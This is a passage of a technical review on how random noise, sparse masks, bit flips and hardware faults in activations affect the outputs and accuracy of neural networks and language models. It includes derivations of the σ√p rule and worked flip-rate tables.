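Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018), in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, derive the exact mean and variance of the output of a network made of a linear layer, a ReLU and another linear layer. Their variance formula requires an input with mean zero and a first layer without offsets. To handle deeper networks, they keep one ReLU layer and replace everything before and after it with linear approximations. They compared the predictions with 75,000 random draws on LeNet,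 a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits. The predicted average score was within 10% of the measured one for most digits, but for the digit 4 the measured average was 58% of the prediction. The measured variance was typically about half the predicted variance. Agreement on the average is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average includes the score without noise, and the shift caused by noise may be a small part of it.

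A similar shift occurs in language models. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, call it perturbation-induced bias: the average of M(x + δ) − M(x) over random disturbances δ. They derive a bound on how far an output can move. With probability at least 1 − φ, an output changes on each of m inputs by less than

C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

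Here φ is the chosen risk of failure, C is the largest average shift on any of the inputs, c is the limit on the disturbance to each of the n elements, and γ is the largest change in the output per unit of disturbance. The second term covers random variation around the average. C cannot exceed γc√n, so making a network less sensitive everywhere limits both C and γ.

Their remedy is to subtract a constant from the affected output. This can help if the disturbance pushes both classes in the same direction, but it fails if both are pushed towards the decision boundary, because a correction that helps one class then hurts the other. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues observed both cases, as well as tasks on which disturbances improved performance. They disturbed the prompts with typing errors and formatting changes, so their results do not show how large the shift is under Gaussian activation noise.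 A noise test can measure the shift by recording both the average and standard deviation of the change in the margin. The earlier estimate σ‖g‖ covers only the standard deviation.

### Normalisation, residual connections and attention

Most current language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square value and multiplies each element by a learned gain. When the noise is small, its component along the signal only makes the vector longer or shorter, so the division removes it. For random noise on 4,096 elements, that component is only about 1/4,096 of the noise's squared length, so RMSNorm with equal gains leaves the relative error almost unchanged.

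LayerNorm subtracts the average of the elements first, which can greatly change the relative size of the noise. Suppose a vector's elements average 10 and have a spread of 0.1, and the noise has σ = 0.05. The relative error is 0.5% before LayerNorm and about 50% after it, because most of the vector's length was in the average. Subtracting the average also removes noise that shifts every element equally. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that neither kind of normalisation is always less sensitive than the other. Both add a small constant inside the division, which limits how much they can magnify short vectors. In controlled calculations, *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) found that raising this constant steadily reduced the change passing through LayerNorm.

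In a network with residual connections, each block takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input and adds its output to the original stream. Noise in the stream therefore reaches the end unless some block cancels it, but the signal grows as blocks add to it. In GPT2-XL the signal grows nearly fivefold, so a relative error of 10% would fall to about 2% if the noise did not change the blocks' outputs.

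In practice, later blocks do respond to the noise. *ECHO* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies rounding errors that enter the residual stream when several chips exchange activations as 4-bit numbers. Citing Budzinskiy and colleagues, it reports that small perturbations in trained transformers grow with depth at the same rate as the stream, so the relative error stays roughly constant instead of falling fivefold. The stream's growth alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much the noise will fade.

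Budzinskiy and colleagues derived a bound that explains why the two growth rates are linked. Each block multiplies an existing error by at most 1 plus a second term. The 1 comes from the residual connection, and the second term depends on the size of the block's weights and on the sensitivity of the normalisation step, which falls as the stream vector gets longer. Reducing the weights that write into the stream makes blocks respond less to noise but also slows the signal's growth. They showed that these effects cancel as long as the stream responds in proportion, and confirmed this in experiments with GPT-2.

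Attention is also nonlinear. It converts scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses those weights to average information from different tokens. If one of two tokens scores 4 points higher than the other, it receives 98% of the weight, and noise that cuts its lead to 3 points reduces that to 95%. If the scores are tied, the same 1-point change moves the weights from 50% each to 73% and 27%. The effect on the output also depends on how different the two tokens' contributions are. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* varied both the score gap and the size of the contributions in a two-token example, and its formula predicted the measured disturbance almost perfectly.

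The learned weights determine which of these situations is typical. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) analyses a single attention layer with Gaussian inputs and very long activation vectors. When the score for two tokens is the match between their vectors, each token attends almost entirely to itself and the layer acts like a matrix. When the score weights are random, each token attends to one randomly chosen token, so a disturbance large enough to change which token is chosen would replace the output completely.

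### Activation plateaus

Language models also resist noise in a way that the linear formulas do not predict. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) predicted that real activations sit on a plateau, where small perturbations barely affect the output, and that perturbations towards a meaningful feature change the output at smaller sizes than random ones do. Their experiments supported both predictions.

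In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed the activations after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another. The output stayed nearly constant over much of the path, then changed abruptly at the boundary of a stable region. Networks with random weights had no stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. A path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of individual units switched on or off along the way. A stable region therefore extends far beyond the range in which any single Jacobian is exact.

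Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, looked for the source of plateaus in GPT-2 Large using pairs of prompts that differed only in their last token. They replaced that token's activations with a series of values between those of the two prompts and followed the effect through the later layers. Plateaus became flatter and boundaries sharper with each layer. Holding the outputs of the feed-forward blocks constant removed the plateaus, whereas holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. Plateaus were almost identical in a version of the model without LayerNorm, so they do not require normalisation. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks were largest at the boundaries, which means that noise has the most effect there. Some prompt pairs showed no plateau, and their outputs changed at a fairly steady rate.

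Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured the change near the end of the network. In Gemma-2-9B, directions for concepts such as gender or wealth had more effect than random directions of the same size. Based on fitted curves, an even mixture of two concept directions had to be about 6% larger than either alone to leave the plateau, compared with less than 1% for mixtures of two random directions.

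They interpret this as possible error correction. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions needs to suppress interference between the features without suppressing the features. The 6% difference is consistent with that idea but small, and they point out other explanations. Training may produce broad regions of stable output, or the layers may pull unusual activations back towards those the model normally produces.

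On a plateau, the output may barely change until the noise crosses a boundary, whereas the matrix formula predicts that doubling σ doubles the disturbance at the output. One therefore cannot safely predict results at a larger σ from results at a small one. Plateaus could also explain why Fornasiere and colleagues saw accuracy change abruptly between neighbouring noise levels, although they did not test that explanation.

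### When noise grows

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured how each transformer block changes an error that is already present. They stored the weights of five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with only 3 bits each, and compared the activations with those of the original models. Their description of each block is

R_out ≈ G × R_in + Q

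R is the squared relative error, Q is the new error that the block introduces, and G is the gain on the existing error. A gain above 1 means amplification. In the middle layers, the small models persistently amplified errors, while the larger ones mostly preserved or slightly reduced them. Small differences in gain compound over many blocks. Over 28 blocks, a gain of 1.1 per block multiplies the relative error (√R) by 3.8, whereas a gain of 0.95 halves it.

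The gain is calculated from the total squared error across all elements, so a few very large elements can dominate it. In a separate test by the same researchers, a similar total measure ranked models of different sizes correctly only 48% of the time. But the median error per element was also lower in the larger models across most layers, so the gain is not the only evidence that larger models have an advantage. The errors came from rounded weights and partly depend on the activations, so they are an imperfect guide to the effects of independent Gaussian noise.

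Depth can also remove the protection that comes from noise being random. Suppose every block stretches one fixed direction by 1.2 and leaves the rest unchanged. Random noise on 4,096 elements starts with 1/4,096 of its squared length along that direction. After 23 blocks, that component is as long as all the others combined, and after 40 blocks the noise is 23 times its original length. Xie and colleagues construct a similar network to show that no depth-independent limit on noise can hold for every architecture. Their guarantee assumes that trained networks do not keep amplifying the same direction, which they support with evidence that consecutive blocks tend to cancel each other's contributions.

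Very small disturbances can behave erratically. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) tracked rounding errors in language models and found that in early layers they either grew rapidly or vanished completely. Below a threshold that depended on the input, disturbances disappeared and the output stayed the same. In a range above it, rounding errors dominated and outputs diverged. An average over inputs can hide this split, because a moderate average error may come from many runs with no change and a few with a large change. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), models that reason step by step also showed signs of deterministic chaos, in which tiny differences can grow into large ones.

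### Why the injection layer changes the result

Noise injected early passes through more layers than noise injected late. Those extra layers weaken the noise in VGG-19 but may amplify it in a small Qwen3 model.

Shinkle and Heimersheim separated the effect of the number of remaining layers from the effect of the injection's position. When they kept the measurement at the last layer and moved the injection earlier, the plateaus became flatter. When they fixed the number of layers between injection and measurement and moved both through the network, early layers flattened the plateaus more than late ones did. An early injection in GPT-2 Large is therefore corrected more, both because more layers follow it and because it passes through the early layers, which correct the most.

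Experiments with hardware faults show a similar pattern. *Not All Errors Are Equal* injected single bit flips into one block at a time while the model produced the first token of its answer. On ARC, a set of science questions, the 32-block model Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2% without a fault. It scored 81.3% to 82.2% with a fault in any of the first 29 blocks, and about 80.3% with a fault in any of the last three. Two other models also did worst with faults in the last few blocks. The proposed explanation is that too little computation remains after a late fault to correct the error. However, late faults lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by only one or two points more than earlier faults did, while a fault in any block lowered it by at least three.

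The position within a block mattered more. In the last block, faults did the least damage just after the feed-forward part expands the vector and the most just after it shrinks it. On the BoolQ reading task, faults after the shrinking step reduced Phi's accuracy from 84.0% to 76.8%. *Not All Errors Are Equal* attributes this to expansion diluting errors and reduction concentrating them. The number of elements may also contribute, because one flipped value is a smaller share of the 16,384 produced by the expansion than of the 3,072 that go straight into the residual stream. Adding Gaussian noise to the same fraction of elements at both positions would remove that difference, so the positions might not rank in the same order.

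Early errors seem to matter, however, when rounding throughout the network affects every token and nearly every element. With the error correction developed by Xie and colleagues, 4-bit communication lowered Llama-3-8B's score on grade-school maths problems from 49.8% to 46.2%. Using 8 bits in the first half of the layers and 4 bits in the rest brought it back to 49.8%. This does not show that early errors matter more than late ones, because increasing the precision of the second half instead might also have helped.

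A tester can separate these influences by injecting noise of the same relative length at each layer in turn and recording the relative error at every later layer, as Arora and colleagues did. If noise injected early reduces accuracy more than noise injected late, the tester can use these measurements to tell whether the later layers amplified the noise or whether it stayed the same size and the prediction was more sensitive to it.

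## How the fraction of elements trades off against the size of the noise

A tester can put the same amount of noise into a layer by disturbing every element a little or a few elements a lot. To a first approximation, the damage depends on the fraction of elements disturbed, p, and the noise magnitude, σ, only through the product σ√p. Disturbing a quarter as many elements therefore has about the same effect as halving σ. This rule lets testers compare results from tests that used different values of p and σ. It works best in wide layers where many elements each contribute a little to the output, and it can be badly wrong when a few elements matter far more than the rest.

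### The σ√p rule

The derivation extends the earlier one for noise on every element. Suppose the later layers respond in a straight line, so the output changes by J(m ⊙ ε), where J is the Jacobian, m the mask and ε the noise. As before, the cross terms between independent draws average to zero when this change is squared. The only new factor in the remaining terms is the squared mask value, which averages p because it is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Adding everything up gives

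expected squared change in the output = pσ²‖J‖²_F

The typical size of the change is the square root of the expected squared change, σ√p × ‖J‖_F. In layer 1 of the small classifier, ‖J‖²_F is 48.25. Noise of σ = 0.1 on every activation gives an expected squared change of 0.48, and so does noise of σ = 0.2 on activations selected with probability 0.25.

A similar step gives the chance that one input's prediction flips. For a given mask, the margin shifts by a normally distributed amount whose variance is σ² times the sum of the squared gradient elements that the mask selects. If the gradient g is spread evenly over many elements, the selected ones hold close to a share p of ‖g‖². With margin M, this gives

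flip probability ≈ Φ(−M ÷ (σ√p‖g‖))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

Suppose the margin M and ‖g‖ both equal 1. Then σ√p = 0.5 whether the noise has σ = 0.5 on every element, σ = 1 on 25% of elements, or σ = 5 on 1% of elements. In each case the margin is two standard deviations from zero, so the prediction flips in about 2.3% of runs.

The rule can hold even where the straight-line assumption fails. Each unit in the next layer adds up noise from all the disturbed elements, and a sum of many small independent terms is close to Gaussian. The variance of that sum depends on p and σ only through pσ², and so does the correlation between the noise in different units. Later ReLUs and activation plateaus therefore receive nearly the same noise at (p, σ) = (0.25, 1) as at (1, 0.5). They affect how much damage a given σ√p does, but the two settings should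 still do equal damage.

To check this rule, a tester can measure accuracy at several values of p and σ and plot all the results against σ√p. If the rule holds, the points fall on a single curve. If the curves for different p separate, either a few elements dominate or something limits the noise on individual elements before the next layer mixes them.

### From one input to an accuracy curve

Different inputs lie at different distances from the decision boundary, so an accuracy curve averages many flip probabilities. Suppose a network has only two classes and gets every clean input right. A third of the inputs have M ÷ ‖g‖ = 0.5, a third have 1 and a third have 2. The formula then gives these flip rates:

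| σ√p | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2.3% | 0% | 6% |
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% | 16% | 29% |

As the noise grows, accuracy barely changes at first because every input is several standard deviations from the boundary. It falls fastest once the noise is large enough to push many inputs across the boundary, then levels off towards 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two classes. With ten equally common classes, accuracy falls towards 10% because overwhelming noise makes the prediction unrelated to the input.

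Real datasets also contain inputs so close to the boundary that even tiny noise can flip the network's answer. Accuracy can still stay flat if the network gets about as many inputs narrowly wrong as narrowly right, because the noise then corrects about as many answers as it spoils. Part of the flat stretch may also come from plotting σ on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the small values, where accuracy barely changes.

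*Internal noise in deep neural networks* reports a curve of this shape for a handwritten-digit classifier with 20 hidden units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Accuracy without noise was about 94%. With noise added to every hidden unit, accuracy stayed nearly constant up to σ ≈ 0.14, then fell to 31.6% at σ ≈ 1.4, still above the roughly 10% expected from guessing. With scaling noise, accuracy began to fall at σ ≈ 0.45 and was still 47.8% at σ ≈ 1.4.

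Language models can follow the same pattern. *NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) added Gaussian noise to the hidden states of five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. With larger σ, accuracy stayed flat at first, then fell steeply and levelled off near chance. S-shaped curves explained at least 94% of the variation. Within a run, the noise shrinks with each reasoning step, so the σ at which accuracy fell does not apply to a test with constant noise.

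Halving p and repeating the sweep should give the same curve, shifted to values of σ about 41% higher, so a tester can't infer p from the curve's shape. A change in shape is a sign that the rule has failed.

### When a few elements matter most

The flip formula assumes that the elements selected by every mask account for close to a fraction p of ‖g‖². Suppose instead that a layer has 1,000 elements, and that one accounts for half of ‖g‖² while the other 999 account for equal parts of the rest. The margin and ‖g‖ are still 1, and each mask selects exactly 1,000p elements.

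| p and σ | Masks that include the sensitive element | Flip rate with it | Flip rate without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 100% | 2.3% | – | 2.3% |
| 0.25 and 1 | 25% | 10% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| 0.01 and 5 | 1% | 39% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The expected squared shift in the margin is 0.25 in every row, as the rule requires. The flip rates differ because sparse noise produces either a small shift or a very large one. A shift of 1.1 flips the prediction as surely as a shift of 5, so much of the squared noise adds nothing to the flip rate. If the tester selects each element independently, the number of disturbed elements varies, and the flip rate in the last row becomes about 0.7% on average and 0.35% for masks without the sensitive element.

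Inputs with wide margins show the opposite effect. With M = 2, the formula gives a flip rate of 0.003%. For the last row of the table, the true rate would be about 0.29%, roughly 90 times as high, because the rare masks that include the sensitive element still flip the prediction 29% of the time. So when sensitivity is concentrated, accuracy under sparse noise starts falling earlier but falls more gradually.

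*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes the same contrast for neurons that fail and output zero. In its best case, the output is the average of n inputs that all equal 1. If each input fails with probability p, the output falls by p on average, with a variance of about p/n. In its worst case, the output copies just one input. It still falls by p on average, but the variance is about p. With p = 0.001 and 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.001 in the best case and 0.032 in the worst.

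El-Mhamdi and colleagues' theorem gives the variance as approximately p times a sum of squared derivatives, the same form as the rule for Gaussian noise. It assumes that p is no more than about 1 in 1,000, that layers have about 100 or more neurons, and that neighbouring neurons do similar work, which rules out a single dominant neuron. They also warn that the underlying approximation can fail for ReLUs. Unlike Gaussian noise, zeroing shifts the average output, and to first order that shift grows in proportion to p rather than √p.

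### Why the spread across masks matters

When p = 0.01 and σ = 5, the true average flip rate is 0.6%. A tester who tries ten masks has a 90% chance of missing the sensitive element in all of them, and would then report a rate of about 0.2%. If one of the ten masks includes it, the tester would report about 4%.

The average also doesn't show how much results vary across masks. If the mask represents a permanent defect, an average flip rate of 0.6% could mean that all chips are slightly unreliable or that one chip in a hundred is nearly useless. A report should therefore give the spread of results across masks, including the worst. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a network fault tolerant if the probability that faults raise its loss by at least a chosen amount stays below a chosen limit, and this definition would work well here.

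The spread in accuracy across masks depends on whether different inputs rely on the same elements. If each input has its own sensitive element, every mask harms a few inputs and overall accuracy hardly varies. If all inputs share one sensitive element, accuracy can collapse under one mask and stay intact under another.

### Outlier activations

In language models, massive activations are obvious candidates for shared sensitive elements. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they occur at a single token position and barely change from one input to another. If there are four of them, a mask includes at least one about 4% of the time at p = 0.01 and 34% of the time at p = 0.1.

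However, a large activation doesn't necessarily have a large gradient. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes how removing extreme activations, or storing them too coarsely, can do damage out of proportion to their number. Removing an activation h changes the margin by about h times its gradient element. If h is 1,000 times the typical value and its gradient is typical, removing it has 1,000 times the typical effect. Gaussian noise with the same σ everywhere changes the margin by about σ times the gradient element, so the size of h doesn't matter to first order. Experiments that remove massive activations therefore don't show that adding noise to them would be equally harmful.

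The choice of unit for σ can reverse this. Noise proportional to each element's magnitude would be enormous on a massive activation. But massive activations stay nearly constant between inputs, so noise proportional to how much each element varies would be small relative to their values.

### Saturation and normalisation

Large noise on a few elements also does less damage than the rule implies if something limits how far each element can move. For example, a chip might store activations in a narrow numerical range that limits the change in each one to between −1 and 1. In the earlier example of 1,000 elements with an evenly spread gradient and M = ‖g‖ = 1, this limit affects few draws when σ = 0.5 on all elements, and the flip rate falls only from 2.3% to 1.9%. With σ = 1 on a quarter of the elements, it falls to 0.3%. With σ = 5 on 1% of them, flips become impossible because the ten noisy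 elements can together shift the margin by at most 0.32.

Once most disturbed elements have reached their limit, raising σ changes almost nothing and the damage depends only on p. A sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, limits noise added before it in this way. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* describes the sigmoid as a filter and reports that it suppressed additive noise especially well.

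Normalisation also limits the total effect of noise, but it can spread the damage from a single element. Suppose a vector of 4,096 elements has a root-mean-square of 1. An error of 640 in one element raises the root-mean-square to about 10, so RMSNorm shrinks the other elements about tenfold. The straight-line formula leaves out this shrinkage because, for small errors, it is proportional to the square of the error.

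*ReaLM* includes the closest published experiment to a joint sweep of p and σ inside a language model. It added identical errors to the results of matrix multiplications in OPT-1.3B, and kept the number of errors times their size constant. σ√p then rises as errors become rarer. For example, it doubles when there are a quarter as many errors, each four times as large. Rare, large errors should therefore do the most damage.

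That is what happened in parts of the model whose output goes to a normalisation step. Performance in those parts stayed acceptable only when the errors were numerous and small. In other parts, such as the one that computes the keys for attention, rare large errors and frequent small ones did little harm, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors severely reduced accuracy. The σ√p rule can explain why medium-sized errors did more damage than small ones, and saturation can explain why large errors did less damage than medium-sized ones. The modelled hardware converts the keys to 8-bit numbers, which caps the size of any error. Because all the errors were identical, they also shifted the average output, which independent Gaussian noise would not do to first order.

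### Noise shared between elements

The cross terms vanish only when the noise draws are independent. In general, the variance of the margin shift is gᵀCg, where C is the noise covariance matrix, whose entries measure how the noise on each pair of elements varies together.

Suppose σ = 5, the gradient is evenly spread with all its elements positive, and ten of 1,000 elements receive the same draw instead of independent ones. The ten effects add up instead of partly cancelling, so the flip rate rises from 2.3% to 26%. The size of the shift is proportional to σp rather than σ√p. If half of the gradient elements are negative, adding the same draw to all 1,000 elements produces no net shift.

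Neurons in physical hardware can share noise, for instance when they draw on the same power supply. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019) found that noise had crucial effects only when it was correlated across groups of neurons, and that independent noise was mostly negligible. That analysis used linear neurons and noise levels taken from a physical device. Semenova and Brunner (2024), in *Impact of white noise in artificial neural networks trained for classification*, tested a wider range of levels in a trained digit classifier. Neither correlated nor independent noise had much effect below σ = 0.2, but at higher levels both clearly reduced accuracy when added to the hidden layer. Adding the same number to every output score cannot affect the prediction, because the scores stay in the same order.

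Semenova and Brunner also tested a remedy that spreads sensitivity over more elements. They replaced each hidden neuron with m copies and divided the copies' outgoing weights by m. The clean output stays the same, but each copy's gradient element is m times smaller, so the gradient's length falls by a factor of √m. With ten copies, σ = 0.5 should therefore do as much damage as σ = 0.16 did before. That is below the level at which accuracy started to change, and they found that the network with ten copies did withstand σ = 0.5. Copying does not reduce the effect of noise that all the copies share.

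Preble and colleagues derive realistic correlations from data. They record how a layer's activations change when the input changes, calculate the covariance of those changes, and draw Gaussian noise with the same covariance. For comparison, they also use noise that keeps the differences in variance between elements but drops the correlations. This second kind of noise acts like a graded mask, since some elements receive much more noise than others. Two such tests can have the same average variance per element and still do very different damage, depending on how the noise aligns with the gradient.

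### Masks chosen by importance

Random selection gives each element the same chance of receiving noise. If the tester chooses the elements, p is a poor guide to the damage, which depends on how much of ‖g‖² the mask covers. In the example with one sensitive element, noise of σ = 0.5 on all 1,000 elements flips 2.3% of predictions. Leaving out only the sensitive element reduces this to 0.2%, although 99.9% of the layer is still noisy. Adding the same noise to the sensitive element alone also flips 0.2%, so that element matters as much as the other 999 combined. Choosing the values to add, instead of drawing them at random, could do more damage with the same elements.

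*Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons* (Liu, Gagnon and colleagues, 2024) uses selective noise in a defence that also saves computation. For each input, an approximation that takes little computation estimates the output of every neuron in a layer. The network then computes exact outputs for the neurons with the largest estimates and uses the estimates for the rest, so the noise is approximation error rather than added Gaussian noise.

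They applied this to ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The ordinary version, trained to resist adversarial inputs, scored 81.7% on clean images. It scored 82.4% with approximate values in 90% of neurons and 79.5% with them in 99%. When they put the noise into the essential neurons instead, accuracy on clean images fell even at 20%.

These results support the idea that a network depends mostly on a small share of its neurons, but they do not show that it can tolerate Gaussian noise in 90% of its activations. Liu and colleagues trained the approximation to match the true values and then fine-tuned the network, so the errors were probably small and the network had adapted to them.

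The measure of importance also matters. Liu and colleagues use the size of a neuron's output, which makes sense before a ReLU because the ReLU discards errors in values well below zero. After a ReLU, size can be a poor measure of importance. In layer 1 of the small classifier, a₁ = 3 is the largest activation and a₂ = 0 is the smallest, but noise on a₂ moves the margin twice as much as noise on a₁.

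How strongly a neuron responds to one class is no better a guide to its importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this selectivity, then removed neurons to see how much the loss increased. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. A tester who wants to protect or target important elements needs to measure their effect on the output directly.

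### What experiments have varied

Few studies vary both the share of activations that receive Gaussian noise and the size of the noise, so the σ√p rule has had little direct testing in large networks. Morcos and colleagues set a growing share of units to zero in one experiment, and in another they added increasing Gaussian noise to all units, scaled to each unit's own variance. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels were more sensitive in both experiments than networks trained on correct labels. These experiments do not test the trade-off, because zeroing a unit and adding noise to it are different disturbances. But Morcos and colleagues repeated the zeroing with ten random orders of units and showed the spread, which many later studies omit.

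More recent tests often vary only σ. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026), for example, raises the noise from 0.03 to 10 times the root-mean-square value of each token's vector but always adds it to every element.

*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) contains a small grid of perplexity scores for a language model's logits, which are its last activations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.

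| Logits with noise | No noise | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 number tokens | 8.30 | 8.80 | 10.27 |
| Whole vocabulary | 8.30 | 19.3 | 252 |

The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average loss per token. Doubling σ multiplied the increase in that loss by 3.6 for the 22 tokens and by 4.0 for the whole vocabulary, close to the factor of four expected if damage grows with σ². The effect of the number of elements fits the rule less well. At σ = 2, noise on the 22 tokens increased the loss by 7% as much as noise on the whole vocabulary, which is far more than their share of a vocabulary, since vocabularies usually contain tens of thousands of tokens. But the 22 tokens were not a random sample, and number tokens may be more likely than most to appear in the text, so the grid supports the σ part of the rule but does not test the √p part.

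Levene and Harris do vary both p and σ in their input tests. In their handwritten-digit result, described earlier, sparse noise was less harmful than the rule predicts, as in the saturation example, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

### Fault rates in weights and activations

Hardware studies more often vary the share of corrupted values, but many of them corrupt weights or flip bits instead of adding Gaussian noise to activations. In *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model*, Greco, Cena and colleagues (2025) tested a normalising flow that detects faults in satellite power systems. This kind of network learns to convert complicated data into a simple probability distribution through reversible steps, so unusual readings stand out as improbable. The researchers set some of the network's weights and biases to zero or added Gaussian noise to them, and counted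 how many previously correct classifications became wrong.

Greco and colleagues corrupted a network's weights and biases, where a single corrupted value affects every input. Damage started when they corrupted about 0.8% of the values. It stopped increasing at about 10% when they used Gaussian noise and about 30% when they replaced values with zeros. They attribute the levelling off partly to the network's activation functions and partly to its design, which lets the input keep influencing the output even when every weight is corrupted. When they corrupted the outputs of only the final layers in each step, damage grew in proportion to the share of corrupted values, for both zeros and noise.

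We would expect a straight line like this if each fault had its own small chance of spoiling the answer. If the damage came from many small disturbances adding up, the flip formula would produce an S-shaped curve instead. The experiments varied the share of values but not the size of the noise, so they cannot show whether a larger σ would have moved the thresholds.

Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, flipped one bit in each selected weight or activation of five image classifiers that use 16-bit numbers. They wanted to find a safer way to divide a network between chips. The figures below are averages over 50 trials and are for the ordinary division, which ignores faults.

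| Bit flipped in 10% of values | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.4% |
| One of the four lowest | 80.4% |
| One of five high-order bits | 54.7% |
| The sign bit | 46.4% |

At a fixed p, then, the loss ranged from zero to 34 points depending on the size of the error. The σ√p rule roughly explains why the low bits are harmless. The typical high-order flip is about 1,800 times as large as the typical low-order one, so by the rule, low-order flips in 10% of values are equivalent to high-order flips in about one value in 34 million. The order of severity differed between networks, though. SqueezeNet scored 18% with high-order flips and 36% with sign flips, while AlexNet scored 41% with high-order flips and 6% with sign flips.

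The loss of accuracy was also far from proportional to p. With random bit flips, ResNet18 fell from 85.2% to 64.0% at a fault rate of 10%, and to 25.4% at 20%. Doubling p raises σ√p by only 41%, but on the steep part of an accuracy curve that can cause most of the loss. Debnath and colleagues also found that two or three layers in each network accounted for much of the sensitivity, so a fault rate averaged over the whole network can hide which layers are responsible.

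Unlike Gaussian noise, a bit flip also produces an error whose size depends on the original value, so no single σ can represent the fault. Flipping the top exponent bit makes 0.75 astronomically large, but it changes 0 to only 2 and reduces 3 to practically zero. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) found that flipping the same bit in the same layer left accuracy almost unchanged for some ranges of activation values and sharply reduced it for others.

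*TreeFI* uses this dependence to estimate failure rates with fewer fault tests. It divides each layer's values into ranges in which a given flip has a similar effect, runs more tests in ranges that are common or hard to predict, and weights each range's failure rate by how often its values occur. On a small image classifier, testing every possible activation fault took 9.4 million injections, while *TreeFI* needed about 35,000 and stayed within its target error of one percentage point. Across five models, it needed on average 45 times fewer activation injections than an earlier sampling method.

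The approach of Bires and colleagues would also suit masked Gaussian noise when the tester already knows which elements are sensitive. In the example with one sensitive element and p = 0.01, a tester could run 50 masks that include the element and 50 that don't, then weight the two flip rates by 1% and 99%. If the tester instead drew 100 masks at random, all of them would miss the element 37% of the time.

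## How much weaker random noise is than a worst-case perturbation

In a layer with n elements, random noise usually has to be roughly √n times as long as a worst-case perturbation to change the prediction. For 4,096 elements, it has to be about 64 times as long. This assumes that the decision boundary is nearly flat around the clean activations. Under the same assumption, a tester can use the error rate under noise to estimate the distance to the nearest error.

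### The √n gap

The shortest step to a flat decision boundary has length M ÷ ‖g‖, where M is the margin and g is its gradient. If the activations have n elements, typically only about 1/√n of a random step's length lies along g, so a random step must be about √n times as long to reach the boundary. A worst-case perturbation changes every element in the direction that lowers the margin, so thousands of tiny effects add up, while most of the effects of random noise cancel.

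Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove bounds on how much weaker random noise is than a worst-case perturbation for linear classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of their n inputs. They centre a sphere on each data point and enlarge it until a chosen share of its surface, such as 1%, lies across the decision boundary. The average radius of these spheres measures robustness to random noise. For a share of 1%, this radius is between 0.31√n and 1.07√n times the average distance to the boundary, which is the average size of the smallest perturbation that reaches it. When n is large, the factor is close to 0.43√n, because 1% of normal draws fall more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 1 ÷ 2.33 is 0.43.

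They also measured the gap for a linear classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 5s, using 784-pixel images scaled to length 1. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08, while random perturbations had to be 0.97 long to reach it, which is 12 times as long and about the length of the image itself. The formula also gives 12, since 0.43 × √784 is 12.0. Two classifiers with curved boundaries were more robust to both kinds of perturbation, but the ratio was still 10 or 11.

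The gap doesn't depend on training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance of order ‖x‖/√n from an input x, and that a single gradient step can find them. We would again expect random noise to need √n times that distance, which is about the length of the input.

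In very narrow layers, random noise may not have to be longer than a worst-case perturbation to cause an error. Layer 1 of the small classifier has three elements, and its nearest error is 0.60 away. Noise that flips the prediction 1% of the time has σ = 0.26 and a typical length of 0.44, so the flips come mostly from unusually long draws. If the layer had 4,096 elements and the nearest error were still 0.60 away, σ would be the same, but the noise would be 16.4 long, or 27 times the distance to the error.

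### Worst-case steps within a random subspace

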